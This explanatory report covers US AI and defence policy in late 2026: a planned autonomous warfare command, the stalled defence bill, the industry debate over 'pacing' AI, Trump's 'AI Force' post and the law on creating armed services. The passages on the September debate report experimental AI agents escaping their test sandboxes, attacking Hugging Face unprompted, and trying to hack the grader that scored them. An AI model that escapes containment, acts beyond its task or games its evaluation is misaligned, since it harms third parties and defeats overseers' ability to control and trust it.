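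In a one-page memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser wrote that the command's mission had official approval and set these dates:

| Deadline | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about powers to buy equipment and other "service-like" powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
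| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work |

As they described it, the command's main job is to work with industry to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and keep supplying them. The aim is to make fighting cost the enemy more than it costs the United States.

The first deadline helps explain why this is a command and not a service. West and Strasiser want the services to create the career fields, so a drone operator would still join the Army or the Navy, wear its uniform and depend on it for promotion. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component under the new headquarters. Drones suit this arrangement because every service uses them, but for different purposes. A naval drone boat has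 to work with a fleet, and a small quadcopter with an infantry platoon. A separate drone service would have to keep sending its people back to the units they came from.

In 2024, Ukraine instead turned its drone troops into a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. It was fighting a land war in which drones did much of the killing, so it could see what such a branch would do each day. The case for a separate branch is less clear for a military that has to prepare for several kinds of war.

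The proposed American command would still take over some of a service's work. Under the Senate committee's version, it would handle doctrine, joint training and "force generation" (producing trained and equipped units), and it would send those units into action through other combatant commands. This is close to the Special Operations Command model. It is also a compromise between people who think the services are too slow with drones and people who do not want to pay for another service.

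It is disputed how much of this needs Congress. Vincent wrote that a new unified combatant command requires authorisation in law, but Trump ordered the creation of US Space Command in 2018 without a new law. The powers to buy equipment and to act like a service are harder to obtain without legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A command set up that way could open on time, but it would probably depend more on the goodwill of the services whose habits it was meant to change.

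Funding is another difficulty. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported in October that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that the bill might not pass. In November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for the defence package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Republicans had only until 3 January, when Democrats would take control of the House after winning it in the November elections. The deadline for choosing a commander was four days later.

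### The defence bill in December 2026

The NDAA was the obvious place to authorise any of these bodies. Mike Rogers, who had proposed the Space Corps in 2017, now chaired the House Armed Services Committee. He and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, released their drafts for fiscal 2027 on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, described the vote as largely along party lines.

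Senate Democrats had already stopped the chamber's defense policy bill from coming to the floor on 14 July, in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The vote was 50 to 46, by Legis1's count, short of the 60 needed to proceed. The bill then sat untouched for months.

Both chambers had written their bills before Trump's post, so neither could have been a response to the AI Force. The Senate committee's bill would authorise active-duty numbers for the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, but lists no AI or cyber service. It would allow the robotic command. Most of its AI provisions are rules for the whole department. They would put the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgement, a list of prohibited uses and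 a central record of incidents. Others call for security standards for AI agents and a study of whether troops who rely on AI are losing essential skills. The House bill would require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

In early December, Senate leaders tried to save the NDAA by attaching it to a larger bill. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and on 3 December Thune took the first procedural step towards a package combining temporary funding, the NDAA and other unfinished business. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that he thought the NDAA had "come together" well enough to pass if it was attached to another bill. The package was still under negotiation, partly over a proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran.

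Four days later there was still no agreement. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that House Republican leaders preferred a separate funding bill. The conservative House Freedom Caucus called the Senate's plan "a mess". As of 7 December, Congress had not authorised the robotic command, and any bill it failed to pass before 3 January would lapse with the outgoing Congress.

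## The dispute over slowing AI that preceded the post, September 2026

One week before Trump promised an AI Force, the head of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, asked the industry to slow down. Leaders of three rival companies at least partly agreed. Trump called the warnings a hoax, and David Sacks, his former AI czar, argued that the country already had plenty of laws covering AI. Congress was deadlocked, and the midterm elections were on 3 November.

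### The warnings up to 11 September

The immediate cause of the dispute was an accident in July. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), experimental OpenAI models broke out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government that summer.

By 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an industry-wide slowdown. On the same day, the company announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

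Much of the alarm came from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who works there on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Pantazi. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that people had used its chatbot, Claude, in attempts to make biological weapons, to spy on Ukraine and to scam dating app users, according to Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026).

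### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the 3,800-word essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on his website on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By "pacing" he meant that they should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training models.

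Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. As he described it, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast depends on capabilities growing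 at the recent rate while alignment hardly improves, which is roughly what he wanted a slowdown to prevent.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. Nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn far more from current models, so even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

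He proposed three steps:

1. **Evaluators inside the companies.** Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they could inspect the training process as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in much the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
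2. **Agreement among democracies.** AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging", Amodei wrote, and would need government support. He was probably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.
3. **Agreement with authoritarian governments.** The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with countries such as China, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

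### How the rival companies answered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". He called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In a longer post on Sunday, he wrote that pacing would have drawbacks, but that competitive pressure in America was no excuse for "recklessness", or for making models more capable faster than researchers could align and monitor them. He thought the drawbacks were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He wanted the government to help with international coordination.

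Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, wrote only "Dario is right". As Grech (2026) pointed out in *Dario Is Right*, Musk had already signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, was more guarded. He wrote that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In July he had already called for "urgent action" during what he described as a "precious window" before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

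Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not advance faster than safety measures. He thought Amodei's idea was worth considering, but that how to carry it out would need serious discussion. A Chinese news site summarised the interview on 17 September (凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026)). Two of Legg's colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, made a narrower demand in an essay published at about the same time. They objected that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less transparent about its reasoning, which matters because readable reasoning gives outsiders a rare chance to study how a model behaves. They thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help, but that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

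The four leaders agreed less than the headlines suggested. Altman accepted the argument and the first of Amodei's steps, Hassabis did not endorse the details, and Musk gave no reason.

### Trump's replies

Trump was in Ireland that weekend. According to Grech, he rejected pacing while still there, arguing that it would give China a competitive advantage, and attributed the concern to unnamed "negative forces".

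On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote six posts about AI on Truth Social. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

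He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it. He wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Huang has also described the risks of AI as overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal.

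Sacks had been saying similar things for some time. According to Basu, he had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

These accusations are not very consistent. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But the remark about open-source AI suggests that the big companies stood to gain, presumably because new rules would hold back competitors who give their models away. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. These accusations about motive have no bearing on whether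 AI systems are becoming harder to control.

### The case against slowing down

The administration's better argument was that many existing laws already apply to AI. At a Politico conference on Wednesday 16 September, Sacks said that any discussion of AI regulation should start with "the regulations that we already have", ABC News reported. He also said that many agencies write rules about AI.

This argument has considerable merit. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, whether or not the offender uses AI. The government had also shown that it could act against an AI company without a new law. Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. If officials could do all that with existing powers,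 a new AI law might mostly add paperwork.

The argument works best for harms that a person causes on purpose and that a court can deal with afterwards. It is weaker for an accident like the one in July, because computer-crime law depends heavily on intent and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecution also doesn't help much if the damage is as large as Amodei feared. And if antitrust law did prevent a joint slowdown, existing law was part of the problem, and the companies would need the government to change it or grant an exception.

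The other argument was about growth and China. Trump said the United States could not afford to lose the AI race, and the boom was already visible in new data centres, chip factories, power plants and share prices. Share prices fell as the alarm spread. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies carried on, the dangerous systems would still arrive, perhaps a little later, and the United States would have less influence over them.

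Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he believed a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. So the disagreement was over whether the United States could slow down without falling behind. That depends on the size of its lead and on whether China would accept limits that others could check.

The evidence on whether China would negotiate was mixed. On 13 September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that AI endangered China's national security, and cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A government with that fear might be willing to negotiate. But Chen also called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", which is close to how Trump saw it. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was to visit the White House the following week.

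### The demands in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, which Pantazi described as AI more capable than humans and able to operate beyond human control. Amodei's plan would let companies keep training better models, and they might one day build superintelligence if they could show it was safe.

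Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, made different demands in a campaign email on Friday 18 September, the night before Trump's post. She wanted the industry to meet strict safety standards under public oversight, and she told Congress not to rescue the big technology companies if the "AI bubble" burst. The second demand was more about money than safety, and it would appeal to voters who doubted that AI was as powerful as its makers claimed, whereas Sanders's ban makes sense only if AI may become very powerful.

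Democrats had not united around either proposal. Republicans controlled both chambers and Trump could veto any bill, so neither proposal was likely to become law in 2026.

### The polls of that week

Pantazi collected three polls, all released in the week of Trump's "hoax" posts.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times-Siena | 1,503 likely voters | Building data centres to power AI | 61% opposed, including 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats |
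| AP-NORC | Americans | AI's impact on the environment | 53% highly concerned |
| Politico-Public First | US adults | The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |

Only the Politico figure concerns the danger that Amodei and Trump were arguing about, and it shows that most Americans did not regard that danger as a hoax. The figure is less dramatic than it looks, because "eventually" sets no time limit and "at least a moderate risk" groups people who are mildly uneasy with people who expect a catastrophe. Someone could also see a moderate risk and still want American companies to go as fast as possible, for fear of what China would do otherwise.

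The other two polls measured attitudes to the industry's physical infrastructure. People may oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use, noise or lost farmland without having a view on whether AI will escape human control. None of the three results shows how many Americans wanted AI development slowed, let alone paused, as Sanders proposed.

The data-centre poll was probably the most important of the three for the midterms. It surveyed 1,503 likely voters, so its sampling error is around 3 percentage points, far too small to account for a 61 per cent majority. According to RTL Today, data centres had become a major campaign issue as Americans objected to the energy they use. They are also a local issue, so candidates can hardly avoid taking a position on them. Trump had defended AI and data centres as targets of a single conspiracy. A Republican running where a company planned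 to build a data centre had to side with either him or nearly half of the party's own voters.

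## The post of 19 September 2026, line by line

Thrasher (2026), in *President Trump announces plans to create an ‘AI Force’*, had reported Trump's post by 1.34 pm Eastern time on Saturday 19 September. Several outlets quoted the post at length, and their versions agree. Sundance (2026), in *President Trump Announces AI Task Force and Pending Appointment of AI Czar*, copied long passages onto a conservative blog. Earle (2026), in *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*, a New York Post story, quotes the same opening word for word. Clarke (2026), in *'Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!' Trump announces 'AI Force'*, a report for the British radio station LBC, also quotes the sentences about the AI Force and the czar.

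### The hoaxes

Trump began with a list of "Hoaxes" that he accused Democrats of inventing to destroy the country. The list starts with Russia and Ukraine, continues with global warming, his two impeachments and two complaints about transgender people, and ends with AI. He promised not to let it happen.

He added "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" to the list. Taken literally, the hoax is the campaign against the industry, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* reported it that way. ABC News and CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported that he had called the fears a hoax, which is a fair reading, since he had done so five days before. But in this passage he attacked the motives of the people he blamed for the safety warnings, without answering any of the warnings.

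Trump then said the campaign had begun with an attack on data centres, which largely failed once people saw that the centres brought higher salaries, lower taxes and safer streets. He said the attackers then went "straight at AI", a bigger target. He compared this to the switch from "Global Warming" to "Climate Change", which he thought covered a larger territory of doubt. His claim that the attack had failed is hard to reconcile with that week's New York Times-Siena poll, in which a majority of likely voters opposed building data centres.

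### The promise to the industry

Trump then wrote that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows". "Watch over" can mean either protect or supervise, but right after "cherish" and "help", it sounds more like protect.

Trump also made an economic case, calling AI the next Industrial Revolution, or the next internet, but larger. He predicted, without giving a date, that it might account for as much as 25 per cent of GDP. He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he meant to keep it there. Earle noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to discuss tariffs and AI with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, the next day. In *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, Curi (2026) presents the economic argument as the main point of the announcement and writes that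 Trump wanted people to discuss the benefits of a building boom worth trillions of dollars instead of the dangers of AI.

### "Looking for BAD"

Trump then qualified the promise, saying the government would also be "looking for BAD" and could do so "very easily" with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". David Sacks had made a similar argument about existing regulation three days earlier, though he was talking about agencies and their rules, and Trump mentioned only the justice system.

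Trump did not define "BAD". Earle took it to mean bad practices by the industry. TMZ's *Trump Says He Will Create A.I. Force and Pick Artificial Intelligence Czar* (2026) took it to mean cases of the technology itself "acting out". It could also mean criminals who use AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of June 2026 already directed the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, steal data or commit other crimes. Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to create compulsory licensing of AI models.

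The three meanings call for different work. Prosecutors know how to charge a thief who used a chatbot, but they may have nobody to charge after an accident like the one in July.

"Very easily" was optimistic even for cases against companies. A judge had ruled the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic illegal, according to *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026). People can also bring civil suits that have little to do with safety. Ma reported that the day before the post, subscribers to AI services sued several AI companies in California, claiming that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law and make their subscriptions less valuable.

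### The AI Force and the czar

Trump then announced the new force. "For this purpose", he wrote, "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did Space Force". He called Space Force a tremendous success of his first term. In the sentence about the czar, which begins "To that end", he promised an announcement "in the near future". He put the word "Czar" in quotation marks and added that only people with a high IQ need apply.

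Earlier on the 19th, Trump had complained that "artificial intelligence" was not a good enough name. The Jerusalem Post reported that he suggested "Superior", "Extreme" or "Supreme" Intelligence. He still called the new body the AI Force. In October he settled on a different name for the technology, "Super Intelligence".

### Three missions the text can support

The AI Force could have been meant to promote the industry, police misuse of AI or use AI in war, and some of Trump's words support each reading.

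| Mission | Words in its favour | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting the AI industry | "Cherish it, help it"; the promise not to hinder growth; the aim of staying ahead of China | Trump did not describe any help that the AI Force would give, such as money, permits or contracts |
| Policing misuse | "Looking for BAD", followed directly by "For this purpose" | He had just written that the existing justice system could do this very easily |
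| Military use of AI | The comparison with the Space Force, and perhaps the word "Force" | He wrote nothing about weapons, troops or war |

The choice between the first two depends mostly on what "this purpose" refers to. The nearest possibility is the search for "BAD" in the previous sentence. ABC News read it that way, and so did Ma, who thought Trump was "hinting at a law enforcement role". But in Sundance's copy, "For this purpose" opens a new paragraph, and the paragraph before it contains both the promise to cherish the industry and the warning about "BAD". The purpose could therefore be both to look after AI as it grows and to deal with trouble along the way.

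Reporters who took the broader view tended to stress that the AI Force would promote the industry. Euronews' *'High I.Q. individuals only'* (2026) described it as a way to help the sector grow, and one version of a technology reporter's story was headlined *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the AI Force would assist the industry's development and, a few lines later, that it would be the one "looking for BAD", although in Trump's sentence the subject was "we", meaning the government.

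Policing fits the wording best, but if the existing system could find and punish "BAD" very easily, it is unclear what a new body would add. Perhaps the AI Force was to look for cases and hand them to prosecutors. It would then resemble a specialised detective bureau and belong most naturally in the Justice Department, where the attorney general already had the June order to carry out.

The AI Force would not resemble the Space Force, which runs satellites. The only means of enforcement Trump named was the justice system, but no military body runs the civilian courts, and courts-martial mainly try service members. Taken literally, the sentence about the courts and the comparison with the Space Force together imply a military service whose job is to help civilian prosecutors. Trump more likely meant the comparison loosely.

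Keith (2026), in *Trump to Create AI Force, Name AI Czar*, offered another interpretation, that the move would centralise the administration's work on AI. This was a sensible guess, because czars usually coordinate departments and several officials had been sharing the job since March. But Trump did not mention departments or coordination in the sentences about the AI Force and the czar.

### Whether he announced a military branch

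Many readers thought Trump had announced a seventh branch of the armed forces. The summary of *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’* (Graham, 2026) compares the AI Force to the Space Force, which it describes as a military service branch. That description is accurate, but the comparison could lead readers to assume that the AI Force would be a branch too. Klippenstein (2026) went further in *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*, using the subtitle "Proposed AI military branch", but in the article he asked whether Trump meant a seventh branch, another command or another agency like the NSA, which conducts electronic spying for the government.

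Trump did not call the AI Force a branch, and in the passages these reporters quoted, he did not mention the military, the Pentagon or Congress. Whether he meant a branch depends on the phrase "much like I did Space Force", which could mean two things. He may have meant that the AI Force would be the same kind of body, or that he was founding it in the same way, as a bold new venture of his own that would also turn out well. Grammatically, "much like" goes with "forming", which slightly favours the second meaning.

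Trump had been far more explicit about the Space Force in June 2018, when he called it "the sixth branch" and gave a general the job of setting it up, neither of which he did for the AI Force.

The military branch was therefore an inference by reporters, though a reasonable one, since Trump chose the comparison and the Space Force is a branch. ABC News and Curi were more careful. ABC News pointed out that another branch would need action by Congress but did not say that Trump had asked for one, and Curi wrote of what would follow "if" the AI Force belonged to the Pentagon. Curi also noted a practical weakness in the comparison, since far fewer federal employees work only on AI than worked on space when the government was looking for people to staff the Space Force.

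The headline on Sundance's blog says "AI Task Force", a term Trump did not use in the announcement. It was as much of a guess as "military branch", but it came closest to what he set up in October.

### Whether the czar would lead the AI Force

News reports also commonly described the czar as the head of the AI Force. Chen wrote for Engadget that the czar would "run this newly made-up agency", and Gizmodo reported much the same. The Jerusalem Post described the czar as appointed "over the force", and Euronews said the czar would oversee it.

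Trump's phrase "To that end" connects the two appointments without putting one under the other. TMZ quoted the sentences about the AI Force and the czar consecutively, and in that order "that end" most naturally refers to his purpose in forming the AI Force. Two people can work towards the same purpose without one being the other's boss. The link would be looser still if the line about staying ahead of China came between the two sentences, because the czar's task might then be to protect the American lead.

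The history of the title also counts against the inference, because Sacks had been AI czar for more than a year without any force to lead. Trump's promise to name "the AI Czar" could simply mean that he was filling the vacancy. Pantazi wrote that the appointment would revive the old role. Thrasher described a much larger job, overseeing the nation's AI industry. Curi's sources expected a smaller one, for an experienced spokesman with Silicon Valley connections who could improve AI's image.

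Trump did not say in the post that the czar would lead the AI Force. It is a plausible guess, and perhaps the likeliest, since he promised both in consecutive sentences and named nobody else to run it.

### What he left out

Trump gave no details on six points that anyone setting up a government body would have to settle:

- what the AI Force would do from day to day
- how much it would cost, and who would pay
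- which department or agency it would belong to
- who would lead it
- when it would start work
- which law allowed him to create it

Trump used "in the near future" only about naming the czar. "I am forming" suggests that work had begun, but he did not mention an order, a memorandum or a bill.

He may still have been serious. His first public remark about a Space Force was just as bare, and he did not sign a directive until 11 months later. The difference is that in 2018 members of Congress had already done much of the planning.

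The White House did not immediately answer questions from ABC News or from Pantazi at Axios. Both published on the day of the post, a Saturday, so a few hours' silence is weak evidence of anything. More tellingly, Curi reported on Monday that the announcement had surprised Trump's own advisers, and that the names circulating for czar included the director of the federal personnel office, a venture capitalist, the national cyber director and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Their varied backgrounds suggest that any plan for where the AI Force would sit had done little to narrow the choice.

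## Who can create an AI Force: what the law requires

Trump could have set up several kinds of AI Force without Congress, but not an armed service. Under the Constitution, Congress creates and funds the armed forces, and the president commands them. Presidents and defence secretaries can set up smaller bodies on their own, but none of these would have given Trump new power over AI companies.

### Why a new service needs Congress

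Article I, section 8 of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "raise and support Armies", to "provide and maintain a Navy" and to make rules for "the land and naval Forces". It also limits any appropriation for an army to two years. Article II makes the president commander in chief.

Judges have had trouble finding the exact line between Congress's military powers and the president's, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on these powers calls "elusive". In an 1866 case about a civilian whom the Army had tried, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress could pass any law essential to fighting a war, except one that interfered with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". But most disputes are about whether Congress is interfering in operations, and creating a service is not a borderline case. When the Congressional Research Service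 looked at the planned Space Force in 2018, it concluded that establishing, organising and funding the armed forces appeared to be Congress's job.

A few people doubt that even Congress can create an AI Force. The National Constitution Center's *Space Force could hit a constitutional roadblock* describes a literalist argument that Congress may create only armies and a navy. That would make the Air Force unconstitutional too, and nobody has seriously pressed the point since the Air Force was created in 1947. The argument would be weaker still against an AI Force, because its members would mostly work at computers on land.

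In Title 10 of the U.S. Code, Congress defined "armed forces" by listing the six services by name. The list, in the section titled *Definitions*, has no closing phrase to cover other forces that a president might establish, and it had not changed as of May 2026. Congress also had to add the Space Force to the definitions of "general officer", "active duty" and several other terms in the same section, because the rules on rank and service depend on them.

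An executive order adding a seventh name to the list of armed services would have no legal effect. Trump could still call a group of military programmers the AI Force, but they would remain Army captains or Navy petty officers, and their own services would still decide their promotions.

A service also needs money, and under Article I, section 9 only Congress can appropriate money from the Treasury. Congress passes two laws a year for each service. For fiscal 2026 the defence spending law gave the Space Force $26.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the service: $14.9 billion for research and testing, $5.7 billion for operations and maintenance, $4.0 billion for buying equipment and $1.5 billion for military pay. The other law, the NDAA, allowed the service 10,400 military members, 600 more than the year before, and an AI Force could not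 enlist anyone until Congress authorised a number of members for it too.

### Worked example: an AI Force as the seventh service

If Trump did want a seventh service and Congress agreed to create one in an NDAA, the law would need more than a sentence establishing it. In 2019, when the House and Senate had rival plans for a space service, the Congressional Research Service's *Military Space Reform* listed questions for them to settle, including how to structure the service and whether to give it a Senate-confirmed civilian leader. Congress would have more questions to settle for an AI Force than it did for the space service.

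| Question | Existing rule or precedent | What Congress would have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent department | There are three military departments; the Coast Guard normally belongs to Homeland Security | Which of these to use, or whether to create a new one |
| Chief | The Space Force chief is a general with a four-year term and needs Senate consent | Rank, term and whether the chief must be a career officer |
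| Officers | The president alone can appoint new officers up to captain; more senior appointments need the Senate | Whether AI engineers could enter at a high rank |
| Promotion | Officers whom promotion boards repeatedly pass over usually have to leave | Whether specialists could stay without rising |
| Transfers | An officer moves to another service only with his or her consent | Which jobs would move, and who would fill them if people refused |
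| Pay | All the services use one table, based on rank and years served | How large a bonus to offer people with AI skills |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | The chiefs of five services have seats; the head of the Coast Guard does not | Whether the AI chief would get a seat, and when |
| Budget | Each service in the Pentagon has its own accounts | Which accounts to open, and which existing ones to cut |
| Boundaries | Cyber Command has its own section of Title 10; the Pentagon's AI office reports to the research chief | Which work each body would keep |

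The choice of parent department would determine much else about an AI Force, because every armed force needs what Title 10 calls a "Secretary concerned", the civilian who signs its regulations and defends its budget. The Department of the Army would be the simplest choice because it has only one service, which is also why the senator behind the failed Cyber Force amendment favored it. An AI Force meant to police misuse would fit better in the Department of Homeland Security, alongside the Coast Guard.

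Finding the members would be harder because Congress has no existing command to rename. The most likely sources are Cyber Command's teams, AI specialists in the existing services and the staff of the Pentagon's AI office, many of whom are civilians who might not want to enlist. According to PolicyRisk's *Transfer of Funds and Employees*, civilian staff can move with a function that the defence secretary transfers within the Pentagon, and unspent money can move too if the president approves, but it must still be spent on its original purpose. Congress could relax that spending rule by statute.

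Congress might instead recruit from industry. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, where they served part-time and kept their careers. Recruits to a full-time service would have to give up a technology company's salary for military pay and accept a promotion system designed to produce commanders. That system would poorly suit someone who is very good at testing models but doesn't want to lead a battalion. Congress could write different rules, but if most members never commanded anyone or went to war, it would be fair to ask why they needed to be in uniform.

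The boundary with Cyber Command may be the hardest part to draft. If a foreign government's AI agents broke into a Navy network, Cyber Command's teams would respond. But an AI Force could claim the job because the intruder is an AI system, and the Navy could claim it because the network is its own. Congress could have the AI Force train specialists and leave operations to Cyber Command, but the AI Force would then look much like the Cyber Force that senators had just turned down. If the AI Force also took over buying computing power and software, its authority would overlap with that of the Pentagon's AI office and every service that buys AI for its own ships, aircraft or vehicles.

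A separate budget might matter more in the long run than any of these boundaries. The Space Force requested $71.3 billion for fiscal 2027, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. That is more than two and a half times what Congress appropriated for 2026, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of funding. Supporters and opponents of a separate service could both cite the request in their favor.

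### What a president can do inside the Pentagon

Trump could give the military more people working on AI without creating a new service. The president can tell the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to form new units or reorganise old ones, an option the Congressional Research Service listed for space in 2018. Such units can become very large. In June 1941 the War Department created the Army Air Forces by changing an Army regulation. They fought the Second World War as part of the Army, and Congress made the Air Force independent in 1947.

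#### A combatant command

Trump could also have established an AI Command under section 161 of Title 10, as he did for space in 2018. That section covers combatant commands, which "perform military missions". An AI Command could therefore plan cyber attacks or run drone swarms, but it could not supervise OpenAI's safety tests, because that is not a military mission.

The command would depend on the services for its forces, though Trump could give it some influence over their work. His 2018 memorandum, for example, made Space Command responsible for providing and training space forces. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and Congress could decline to fund the headquarters.

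#### A defence agency

Section 191, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, limits defence agencies to shared supplies and services. Running computing centres, storing data and testing models for all the military branches would plausibly qualify, but fighting and investigating private companies would not.

In March 2019, nine months before Congress created the Space Force, acting Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan set up the Space Development Agency to build satellites faster. The agency later moved into the Space Force. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth could have done the same for AI, perhaps by enlarging the Pentagon's existing AI office. That would have been the quickest way to get a permanent military organisation with "AI" in its name.

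#### Moving existing work

Hegseth could also have moved work between parts of the Pentagon under section 125, which lets the secretary reorganise to save money or avoid duplication. But the secretary may not substantially transfer or abolish a function that Congress has assigned by law, according to the U.S. Code. The secretary could therefore move a project that a predecessor had started by memorandum, but could not take over the cyber duties that Congress has given to Cyber Command.

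Until 1986 the secretary could transfer even these functions after reporting the plan to Congress, unless Congress rejected it. Congress removed this power in the law that gave the combatant commands their modern form. It may have done so partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that one chamber could not veto executive action by itself.

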